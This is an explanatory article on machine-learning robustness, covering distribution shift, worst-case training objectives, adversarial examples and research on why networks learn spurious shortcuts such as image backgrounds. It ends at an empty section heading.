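# Robustness to distribution shift and adversarial inputs

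## What does it mean for a model to be robust?

Robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep working when its inputs differ from the data it learned from. Such a model is a function that a computer fits to examples. Given thousands of photographs with labels such as "cow" or "camel", a training procedure adjusts the function's numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels. Models read medical scans, steer cars, block spam and, in the case of language models, write text and operate software. In use, they receive inputs unlike any in their training data. This can happen because the world has changed since the data was collected, because the model now works in a different place, or because someone chose the input to make the model fail.

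*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness, gives one example of distribution shift and one of an adversarial input. A model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease matched certified ophthalmologists during development, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because clinics had taken them in poor light. In the second example, attackers disabled part of a self-driving car's vision system by placing a coloured patch in a street scene.

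### The assumption behind ordinary training

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation. It chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ its correct label, and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows with the size of the error. The developer wants a low expected loss on future examples. The average loss over the training sample approximates this expected loss well only if future examples come independently from the same probability distribution as the training examples.

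The usual test of a model does not check this assumption. Developers shuffle their data, set part of it aside and measure accuracy on that part, so training and test data share a distribution by construction. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) write in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that shuffling "is something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". Their example is MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers working under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed the writers evenly across the training and test sets. Accuracy on such a test set is called in-distribution accuracy. The formula above does not constrain out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on examples from another distribution.

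*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) lists three reasons why ordinary training can give poor results: too few examples, errors in the labels, and a deployment distribution that differs from the training distribution. More data from the same source solves the first problem and averages out some of the label noise, but it doesn't reduce the difference between the training and deployment distributions.

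*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) measured that gap using photographs from twenty camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, in the American Southwest. The researchers trained a classifier on ten of the sites, then tested it on images taken at those sites on other days and on images from nine new sites. The species and the region stayed the same, which makes the comparison unusually clean. Error on fifteen classes of animal was 19% at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both test sets, so a change in which animals appeared probably does not explain the difference. The background does not fully explain it either. When the researchers cropped each image to the animal, error fell to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones, a larger relative increase than with the full images. Lighting, camera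 type and viewing angle also vary between sites, and cropping does not remove those differences.

### Four kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution, $P_{\text{train}}(x,y)$, and the distribution of the data a model is used on, $P_{\text{test}}(x,y)$. Each can be written as $P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$ or as $P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$, and researchers name most shifts after the factor that changes.

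- **Covariate shift**: the inputs $P(x)$ change while the relation $P(y\mid x)$ holds. A classifier trained on photographs of chairs and bicycles meets paintings of them, an example from Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*.
- **Label shift**: the frequencies of the labels $P(y)$ change while $P(x\mid y)$ holds. Flu becomes commoner in winter, but a patient with flu has the same symptoms as before.
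- **Concept shift**: the relation $P(y\mid x)$ itself changes. A dry cough and a lost sense of smell were much better signs of COVID-19 in 2020 than they were of the variants of 2022.
- **Subpopulation shift**: the data consist of several groups, and only the proportions of the groups change. A model trained mostly on young patients moves to a hospital whose patients are mostly old.

Real cases rarely fit neatly into one category. Freiesleben and Grote classify the COVID example as label shift, but the link between symptoms and disease changed, which fits concept shift better. In the notation of *Mind the GAP* (2024), the test distribution under subpopulation shift is a mixture $\sum_g \beta_g P_g$, where $P_g$ is the distribution within group $g$ and the developer does not know the weights $\beta_g$ during training. *Change is Hard* (2023) distinguishes cases where a label is rare in training,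 where an attribute such as the patient's age band is rare, and where an attribute is correlated with a label in training but not in the test data. The hardest case is an attribute that is missing from the training data altogether, because the developer then has no examples of that group to give more weight to.

A model's use can also cause the distribution shift that makes it fail. If a bank uses a model to set interest rates, applicants learn which behaviour gets them a lower rate and change theirs, so the model scores a population that differs from the one it was trained on.

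A developer who knew the test distribution could correct for much of this. The classical remedy, described by Liu and colleagues, is to multiply the loss on each training example by the ratio $P_{\text{test}}(x,y)/P_{\text{train}}(x,y)$. The weighted average is then an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on the test distribution, provided the training distribution covers everything in the test distribution. But developers rarely know this ratio, and at best can say which test distributions they consider possible.

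### The worst case over a set of distributions

That retreat, from one known distribution to a set of possible ones, leads to the formula that holds the subject together:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

The set $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution that the developer wants to allow for. For given parameters, the inner maximum is the model's expected loss on the distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ where that loss is highest. The outer minimum picks the parameters that make this worst-case loss as low as possible. This is called distributionally robust optimisation. Hanselle and colleagues show that a broad class of robust training methods are special cases of one such formula. The methods differ in the set, in the distribution at its centre, and in whether they minimise the loss on the worst distribution in the set or the best.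 Using the best makes sense when one suspects that the training data are contaminated and that the loss on the true distribution would be lower. Ordinary training is the case in which $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the empirical distribution of the training data.

For natural shift, $\mathcal{U}$ holds the distributions that a change of circumstances could produce, such as a different hospital, camera or year. Proposals define this set differently. Arjovsky and colleagues take the maximum over all "environments", including unobserved ones. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) uses the distributions that result from interventions on the system that generates the data. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) includes every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution. The worst of these distributions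 puts extra weight on the examples with the highest loss, so the approach offers some protection to subpopulations that nobody has labelled.

For subpopulation shift, $\mathcal{U}$ contains all mixtures of the known groups. The expected loss on a mixture is the weighted average $\sum_g \beta_g R_g$, where $R_g$ is the expected loss on group $g$. An average is never larger than its largest term, so the maximum is reached by putting all the weight on one group, and the problem reduces to minimising $\max_g R_g$, the loss on the group where the model does worst.

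For adversarial inputs, $\mathcal{U}$ holds every distribution that an attacker can make by altering the examples within some limit, for instance by changing each pixel by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. The attacker can choose the alteration $\delta$ separately for each example, so the maximum moves inside the expectation:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

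An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model err, but that a person would still judge correctly. The threat model is a description of what the attacker knows, what they may change, and by how much. It includes the set $\Delta$ of permitted alterations.

A claim that a model is robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the set of distributions it covers. A classifier can withstand every pixel change of size $\varepsilon$ and fail at a new hospital, or the reverse, because the two claims cover different distributions. Freiesleben and Grote reach the same conclusion from the philosophy of science. They divide a robustness claim into four parts: a target that should stay stable (usually performance in use), a modifier that may change (usually the deployment distribution), a domain that specifies how far the modifier may change, and a tolerance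 for how much the target may move. The domain corresponds to $\mathcal{U}$. Their definition concerns stability, whereas the formula concerns the level of loss. The difference matters in edge cases such as a model that guesses at random, which is perfectly stable, so they make good performance under training conditions a precondition for robustness.

It is hard to choose a set of shifts that is large enough to protect against new conditions but small enough to exclude conditions that cannot happen. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives a medical example in which the shift affects who receives a laboratory test. With a common general-purpose set, the worst case is one in which doctors always test healthy patients and never test sick ones. The loss in that case is of little use to a hospital, so the paper argues for sets that experts describe with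 a few interpretable parameters.

Robustness also has a logical limit. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits must keep its answer whenever any realistic image changes by less than a fixed distance $\varepsilon$. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, shows that if any realistic image can be morphed into any other without leaving the realistic images, only a classifier that gives them all the same answer can meet this requirement. Otherwise, a chain of realistic images, each less than $\varepsilon$ from the next, would connect an image classified as a 2 to one that is not. The requirement would force each image in the chain to be classified as a 2, including the last, which is a contradiction. Letting the protected distance vary from input to input avoids the contradiction, but Hornischer judges that version too weak and sees more promise in a probabilistic one.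 Empirical researchers already do something similar when they report the share of test examples on which a model withstands attack, accepting that some images lie near a boundary.

### Cows, camels and the measures of accuracy

The standard illustration of this comes from the opening of Beery and colleagues' paper, where they ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. It labelled a cow in a pasture with 99% confidence and missed a cow on a beach. Arjovsky and colleagues added camels and turned it into a thought experiment about a network that classifies green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. Some later papers, including *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), incorrectly report that Beery and colleagues had trained such a network. Beery and colleagues ran their experiments on the camera traps.

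A hypothetical dataset contains 1,000 photographs of cows and 1,000 of camels. Of the cows, 950 stand on grass and 50 on sand; of the camels, 950 stand on sand and 50 on grass. Two rules could be used to classify them. The background rule uses only the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. The shape rule uses only the animal's outline and, because some outlines are unclear, gets 92% right whatever the background.

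| | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on the training mix | 95% | 92% |
| Accuracy on cows on sand and camels on grass | 0% | 92% |
| Average accuracy with random backgrounds | 50% | 92% |
| Accuracy when an attacker may replace the background | 0% | 92% |

The animal's shape is a core feature, meaning a property of the input that keeps predicting the right answer across the shifts one cares about. The background is a spurious feature, or shortcut, meaning one that predicts the right answer in the training data but stops doing so under at least one of those shifts. A group is a set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so there are four groups here. Cows on sand and camels on grass are the minority groups, in which the spurious feature predicts the wrong label. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group where the model does worst,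 and it is 0% for the background rule.

Ordinary training prefers the background rule, since 5% error is less than 8%. Nor would it help to let the model use both cues. If the mistakes of the shape rule are unrelated to the background, then on this mix the best policy when the cues disagree is to follow the background every time, which is the background rule again. The fault lies in the objective and the data, before any question arises of how a network searches for a solution. (Real networks often lean on the background even when shape would serve them perfectly, which needs a separate explanation.)

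The last row of the table adds an attacker and three more measures. Suppose the threat model allows the attacker to put any background behind the animal but not to alter the animal itself. Clean accuracy is accuracy on the unaltered photographs, which is 95% for the background rule. Robust accuracy is accuracy when the strongest attack tried within the threat model has altered each input. For the background rule it is zero, because the attacker can always supply the wrong background. Random backgrounds only halve the rule's accuracy, because some of them still lead it to the right answer.

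Attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attack makes the model fail, and it depends on which cases are included in the denominator. The background rule classifies 1,900 of the 2,000 photographs correctly before the attack, and the attack turns all 1,900 into errors. The success rate is 100% if only the photographs that the rule had classified correctly are counted, or 95% if all photographs are counted. Both figures are legitimate, so readers need to know the denominator to compare studies.

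### Spurious with respect to what?

Let $q$ be the share of animals that stand on their usual background where the model is used. The background rule then has accuracy $q$, while the shape rule has accuracy 92% whatever $q$ is. If $q$ could be anywhere between 0 and 1, the background rule's worst-case accuracy is 0, so the worst-case formula selects the shape rule. If a farm keeps its cows in pasture and its camels in sandy pens, and can guarantee that $q$ will never drop below 0.93, the same formula selects the background rule, and it is reasonable to rely on the background there. The choice changes because the model has to handle a different set of distributions, even though the photographs are the same.

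The type of shift also depends on how we describe the input. If we look at whole photographs, randomising the backgrounds is a subpopulation shift, because the same four groups appear in new proportions. If we look only at the background, it is a concept shift, because the probability that an animal on grass is a cow has fallen from 95% to 50%. Liu and colleagues use this contrast to define a spurious feature as one whose relation to the label differs between environments, while the core feature's relation to the label stays the same.

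Not everyone uses "spurious" in this sense. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal and comes from chance or from a third variable that drives both quantities. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) sorted 287 machine-learning papers by their reasons for calling a correlation spurious. Only 12 papers (4%) relied on causality. In 44% the reason was that the correlation does not generalise to new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it does harm, and in 18% that a person would not use it (a paper could give several reasons). All four reasons can apply to the same correlation. For example, a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, and the token's position varied between hospitals. The token will mislead the network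 at another hospital, it has nothing to do with lungs, a patient could be harmed by the error, and no physician would diagnose from it.

Definitions of a spurious correlation can disagree. Bell and Wang observe that the range of the tides correlates with how bright the night is, because the moon drives both. The correlation is spurious by the causal definition, but it is stable, and one could use it to predict tides quite well. In a small model by Arjovsky and colleagues, a correlation is unstable even though it reflects a direct causal link. A quantity $Y$ equals its cause $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$, which equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. When $\sigma^2=10$, a prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ alone has a mean squared error of 10. The best linear prediction from both quantities gives $X_2$ a weight of 10/11 and cuts the error to about 0.9. But if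 someone sets $X_2$ to a million, that prediction is absurd. The only predictor whose error stays finite under all such interventions is $X_1$ by itself. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore count the correlation with $X_2$ as spurious, although $Y$ causes $X_2$. Under the definition in *Spawrious* (2023), a paper that introduces a set of test images, $X_2$ would not qualify as spurious, because a spurious feature must neither cause the class nor result from it.

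Purely statistical definitions are also incomplete when they don't say which distribution they refer to. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, calls an attribute spurious when it is "non-predictive" of the label. But the attribute must be predictive in the training data, or no model would pick it up, so the definition must refer to some other, unnamed distribution. Bell and Wang find that researchers throughout the literature require a correlation to generalise but rarely say to what. No correlation survives every possible change, so if a correlation had to generalise to all of them, every correlation would be spurious.

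Human-centred definitions appeal to a more familiar standard, but *Spawrious* points out that people use context too, and it reserves the word "harmful" for a feature that triggers the prediction by itself, with no animal in the picture. Bell and Wang add that visual perception differs between societies, and that in medical diagnosis developers often want a system that outdoes people. A feature can also be objectionable because relying on it causes harm. Online comments that mention minority groups are more often abusive than other comments, and a filter that relies on this will suppress innocent remarks about those groups even if the correlation never weakens. That is a good reason to forbid the cue, but it concerns fairness rather than robustness, and no test under distribution shift would reveal it. For questions of robustness, the definition in terms of shifts has a practical advantage,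 because one can check it by naming the shift, applying it, and measuring what happens to accuracy.

### From spam filters to safety agendas

Research on natural shift and research on attacks began separately. Statisticians treated natural shift as a sampling problem. In 2000 Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed how to reweight training data under covariate shift, and over the following decade "dataset shift" became a recognised topic in machine learning. Research on attacks came from computer security. In January 2004, at a conference on spam at MIT, John Graham-Cumming showed that one learning program could defeat another, a spam filter, by discovering which words to add to a message to get it through. In the same year Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues analysed how spammers could evade linear classifiers with such "good words". Many researchers hoped that non-linear models would resist these attacks.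 Around 2013 Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their colleagues showed that neural networks could be fooled too, using a model's own gradients, which measure how its output responds to each part of the input, to construct the inputs.

AI safety researchers then took up both lines of research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) named distributional shift as one of its five problems. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) made robustness the first of its four research areas, covering both rare events and adversaries. Its example of a rare event is a stop sign that a car should disregard because it is printed on a shirt or because a traffic officer is holding it upside down. The paper criticized most work on adversaries for considering only tiny changes to an input, since malware developers have no reason to keep their changes small. It also suggested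 that training a system against adversarial worst cases might prepare it for unusual events that nobody intended.

That remains a conjecture, and the literatures on distribution shift and adversarial inputs have only partly merged. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, includes performance under distribution shift in its definition of reliability but covers attacks in a separate chapter on security.

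## Why do models learn spurious features?

Before training, a classifier gives every photograph in the cow and camel example an even chance of showing a cow. Its average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that it assigns to the correct label, is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Developers train most classifiers by minimising this loss, which also goes by the name of cross-entropy. Suppose the model now learns one thing only: to put the probability of a cow at 95% on grass and 5% on sand. The loss falls to

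$$-0.95\ln 0.95-0.05\ln 0.05\approx 0.199.$$

The loss cannot go below zero, so a model that uses only the background and ignores the animal achieves 71% of the loss reduction possible in training.

The shape also helps less once a model uses the background. On its own, the shape rule, which is 92% accurate, would cut the loss by 0.414, from 0.693 to 0.279. Added to the background, it cuts the loss by 0.092, from 0.199 to 0.106. The two cues largely duplicate each other, so whichever one the model learns second reduces the loss much less than it would alone.

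### What a well-classified example contributes

Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to how steeply the loss falls when that parameter moves. Let the label $y$ be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let the sign of the model's output $f(x)$ be its answer. The margin $m=y f(x)$ is positive when the answer is right, and it grows with the model's confidence. The log loss is then $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and its slope has size

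$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

An example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gives the right label. This factor is 0.5 when the model is undecided, 0.05 when the probability is 95%, and about 0.00005 at a margin of 10.

A model with two weights shows how this affects the core feature. Let $f(x)=w_b b+w_s s$, where $b$ is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and $s$ is +1 for a cow's outline and −1 for a camel's. Suppose for now that the outlines are always clear. Every photograph pushes $w_s$ upwards, with an average force of 0.5 at the start. Now suppose $w_b$ reaches 2.94, which corresponds to 95% confidence, while $w_s$ is still near zero. The photographs with the usual background now push with a force of 0.05 each, and the exceptions, which the model gets confidently wrong, push with 0.95 each. The average is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095.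 That is less than a fifth of the original force, and half of it comes from the 100 exceptions among the 2,000 photographs.

This slows the learning of the shape but doesn't stop it. In a model with only two weights, the 100 exceptions keep increasing its reliance on the shape until the shape decides every case. A large network can reduce the loss on 100 photographs in other ways, such as memorising them, and they then contribute less and less to learning the shape.

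### Imperfect and perfect core features

When the core feature does not fully determine the label, the model with the lowest loss must also use the spurious feature. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this a structural failure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). One of their examples is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink improved predictions on the training distribution, possibly because the doctors knew things that the image does not show. Similarly, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that in regression there is a trade-off between dependence on the spurious feature and test loss, so some dependence can improve in-distribution performance.

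In many tasks, a model could reach low loss without using spurious features, so the incentive described above is only part of the explanation. For example, researchers use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to train classifiers of hair colour. The hair in the picture determines the label, so a model doesn't need to use gender. But only 1,387 of about 162,000 training images show blond men. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) reports that an ordinarily trained network reached 94.6% accuracy on average and 40.4% on blond men.

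D'Amour and colleagues point to underspecification as a cause. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Similarly, a system with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions, and incidental details of the method decide which one comes out. The researchers trained the same network on the same data several times, changing only an arbitrary detail such as the random seed, and compared the copies on stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary held-out data does not. Copies with matching held-out accuracy behaved differently on these tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. A structural conflict between held-out accuracy and the desired behaviour would instead have given every copy the same defect.

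Underspecification explains why the usual test fails to expose a shortcut, but not why training produces shortcuts so regularly. It also applies only when the spurious correlation is perfect or nearly perfect. If the outlines in the cow and camel data were always clear, a network that used them would beat one that used backgrounds by five percentage points on held-out photographs, so developers could tell the two apart. If training still produces the worse model, the cause must be the training procedure.

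### Predictive features and easily extracted features

One possible explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency of gradient-based training to find simple models, which is often credited with making neural networks generalise well. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature. They built data in which one coordinate separated the classes with a single cut, while in each of the others the classes alternated in five or seven bands. Every coordinate predicted the label perfectly. To see which coordinates a trained network used, they shuffled a coordinate's values across examples, which breaks its link with the label.

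Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex ones together had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex coordinates, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one. Similarly, when four standard image networks were given pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, they used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could classify the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

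In those experiments, the simple feature was as predictive as the others. In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues separated how predictive a feature is from how easily a network can extract it. They added noise to the simple coordinate so that it could predict only 95% of the labels, and left the seven-band coordinates perfectly predictive. Networks of six sizes still relied on the simple coordinate alone and scored between 94% and 95% on test data from the same distribution. The incentive to reduce loss cannot explain this preference for the easier feature, because using the seven-band coordinates could have raised in-distribution accuracy by about five points. A boundary that uses one coordinate also lies close to the data, so small adversarial changes can move inputs across it.

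It is less clear how far this carries over to natural images, where nobody has a comparable count of the pieces in the decision boundary for a feature such as "cow-shaped". Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because features are easier to define there. They give a rigorous definition of simplicity bias and a proof for networks with one hidden layer.

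### Gradient starvation

The term gradient starvation comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which showed that a frequent feature can slow the learning of a rarer one by using up the gradient. The two-weight calculation above is a small instance. *Gradient Starvation* gives a stricter definition that concerns the end of training as well as its speed. Let $s_1$ be the strength of feature 1 in the data, and $z_2^*$ the trained model's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

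$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}s_1^2}<0,$$

so that making the first feature stronger leaves the model with a weaker response to the second. The paper proves that this happens with cross-entropy loss when two features of unequal strength are coupled. The proof covers linearised networks, which are so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their parameters.

An experiment with points in a plane shows how abrupt the effect can be. When a straight line could not quite separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a vertical line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, other optimisers and the usual forms of regularisation did not change this.

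If vanishing gradients are the cause, preventing them from vanishing should help. The researchers tested this by penalising large outputs, which stops the margins on easy examples from growing. They used Colored MNIST, in which a digit's colour predicts its label in training but the relationship is reversed in the test. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, where label noise made 75% the highest possible score. The network had still learned the colour, but its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh them. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the test data, as they did for the methods they compared it with, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for the penalty as a practical remedy.

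### Geometric and statistical skews

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks with as few complications as possible. The core feature predicts the label perfectly with a linear boundary, while the spurious feature takes two values and is sometimes wrong. If a model still relies on the spurious feature, the cause can't be that the core feature is noisy or that the spurious feature is simpler.

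The paper starts with the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights, measured by Euclidean norm, of all linear classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent on log loss approaches this classifier when a straight boundary can separate the classes. If the cow and camel data are reduced to four points, one for each combination of animal and background, the max-margin classifier ignores the background completely. The paper identifies two reasons why real classifiers still use it.

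The geometric skew arises because real examples of a class differ. On handwritten digits, the norm needed to separate the classes by the core feature grows with the number of examples, probably because larger samples contain harder cases. Fitting only the minority examples with the core feature therefore takes a much smaller norm than fitting everything. A classifier can use a modest weight on the background for the majority and a small core component for the exceptions, and this costs less than relying on shape throughout. Let $r$ be the norm needed for the minority divided by the norm needed for all the examples. With a spurious feature of ±1, the weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ that the max-margin classifier gives it satisfies

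$$1-2\sqrt r\;\le\; w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac1r-1 .$$

Reversing the background reduces the margin by $2w_{\text{sp}}$. If $r$ is below 1/16, the lower bound on $w_{\text{sp}}$ exceeds one half, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified.

The statistical skew appears even in the four-point data because training stops after a finite time. In the first steps, all examples have about the same loss, so gradient descent increases the background weight in proportion to the correlation, and later gradients are too small to undo this quickly. With exponential loss, a closely related case, a 95% correlation makes the background weight settle at about 1.47, while the shape weight grows only as the logarithm of training time. Halving the background's relative influence therefore requires roughly squaring the training time.

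To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues built a balanced dataset with two copies of each image, one with the usual cue and one with the opposite cue. They then duplicated the images with the usual cue until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates leave the geometry unchanged, so any extra reliance on the cue had to come from frequency. Networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the cue, both for digits and for small photographs.

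### Small weights and memorised exceptions

The max-margin classifier can also go wrong when examples carry noise that a model can use to memorise them. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 coordinates. One coordinate was the label itself. Another, the shortcut, agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large. The remaining 298 were random noise. The model fitted the training data perfectly, but its accuracy stayed below 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. This was true even after 50,000 passes through the training set, with a training loss near $10^{-9}$.

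Training again favors the shortcut because using it can give a smaller norm. The shortcut is large, so a small weight on it produces a large margin. The model fits the exceptions, about 100 examples, through their noise. Weights formed by summing the noise vectors of these examples raise their margins in proportion to the dimension $d$, while the effect on other examples grows only as $\sqrt d$. The combination of shortcut and noise can therefore have a smaller norm than a classifier that uses mainly the core feature. Puli and colleagues prove that it does when the exceptions are few, the shortcut is large enough, and there are enough noise coordinates. They also prove that a classifier with exactly equal margins on all examples would use only the core feature, provided there are more examples than coordinates. This attributes the problem to cross-entropy, which does not constrain how far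 margins exceed the required minimum.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, had found a similar pattern of memorisation in larger models. They trained networks of increasing width on CelebA and weighted the examples so that each group counted equally. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group in testing. Networks wide enough to fit every training example misclassified more than 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and models that fitted all the training data did no better than 42.4%. (Without the weighting, worst-group error was poor at every size.)

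The large networks had classified every minority training example correctly, so they must have used details that did not carry over to new examples. Sagawa and colleagues explain this by comparing how many examples each solution must memorise. If the core feature is noisy, a model that relies on it must memorise a fraction of all $n$ training examples. A model that relies on a cleaner spurious feature need only memorise the $n_{\min}$ minority examples. In their linear model, the squared norm grows in proportion to the number memorised, so the minimum-norm solution uses the spurious feature when $n_{\min}$ is much smaller than $n$. In simulations, larger models no longer did worse on the worst group when they either balanced the groups or replaced the spurious feature with noise.

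### A proof for a network that learns features

Most of these proofs concern linear or linearised models, which do not learn new features during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) analyses a two-layer network that does. Both layers train together on log loss by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with a fresh batch of examples at every step.

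Each input consists of $d$ coordinates equal to +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two coordinates, $y=-x_1x_2$, which is +1 exactly when they differ. Neither coordinate alone predicts the label. The third coordinate is the shortcut. It equals the label except on a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, so a small $\lambda$ means a strong correlation. The other $d-3$ coordinates are random. For each neuron, the proof tracks the size of its input weights along the XOR pattern, $w_{\text{sig}}$, and its weight on the third coordinate, $w_{\text{sp}}$. The learning rate is $\eta$ and the initial size of the weights is $\theta$.

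**Phase Ia** is very short, lasting on the order of $\sqrt{\log d/d}\,/\eta$ steps. Some neurons start with a shortcut weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ whose sign is opposite to that of their output weight. During this phase, $w_{\text{sp}}$ crosses zero and takes the same sign as the output weight.

**Phase Ib** lasts on the order of $\log\log d/\eta$ steps. Once the signs match, the shortcut weight grows exponentially, by about $\eta(|w_{\text{sp}}|+\theta)$ per step. The XOR component can grow at a similar rate, but the term that starts its growth is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. Nothing suppresses it yet. By the end of this phase, the network classifies a typical input by the sign of $x_3$ alone.

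**Phase II** takes up most of the training. The shortcut now gives majority examples a positive margin and minority examples a negative margin of about the same size, $\bar\gamma$. Its own growth slows, to about

$$\eta\, w_{\text{sp}}\left(1-\lambda-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar\gamma}}\right)$$

per step. The growth of the XOR component carries a factor $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, so a larger shortcut margin suppresses it more. This is the shrinking gradient of the cow and camel calculation, now in a network that has to discover the core feature for itself.

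By the theorem, after about $\log d/\eta$ steps, with probability at least $1-d^{-C}$ for a large constant $C$, accuracy is at least $1-d^{-C}$ on the majority and at most $d^{-C}$ on the minority. As $d$ grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0. With a suitable initial scale, the network has by then seen roughly as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

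The theorem requires $\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$ because the shortcut weight keeps growing only while $e^{-\bar\gamma}$ exceeds $\lambda$. During Phase II the margin $\bar\gamma$ rises to about $\log\log d$, at which point $e^{-\bar\gamma}$ is about $1/\log d$. The exceptions must therefore become vanishingly rare as the dimension increases. This is a severe restriction, since a real dataset has a fixed share of cows on sand. The Phase I result holds for any constant $\lambda$ below one half.

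For constant $\lambda$ the evidence is preliminary and points the other way. The shortcut margin stops growing at $\gamma^*=\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, where the pushes from majority and minority cancel. For an idealised single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the XOR component then grows exponentially at the rate

$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*$$

and eventually overtakes the shortcut. With 5% of exceptions, $\gamma^*$ is 2.94 and $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is 0.095, the same figures as for the cows. Reducing the exceptions from 10% to 1% lowers $R$ from 0.40 to 0.09, so the wait becomes more than four times as long. In simulations with 100 coordinates and ten neurons, some neurons did pick up XOR at around step 500 when $\lambda$ was large enough. Others kept the shortcut, and the network never lost it.

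The proof also assumes batches large enough to average out most of the randomness in SGD, but that randomness may affect which features a network learns. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, treat training examples as players that reinforce either a "core" or a "shortcut" part of the network. In their model, training on the full dataset at each step favours the shortcut, while training on small batches favours the core feature. Smaller batches also reduced shortcut bias in their experiments on Colored MNIST. Their theory is limited to squared error, and it cannot explain how the two parts form because it assumes that they already exist and are separate.

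### Where shortcuts sit in a network

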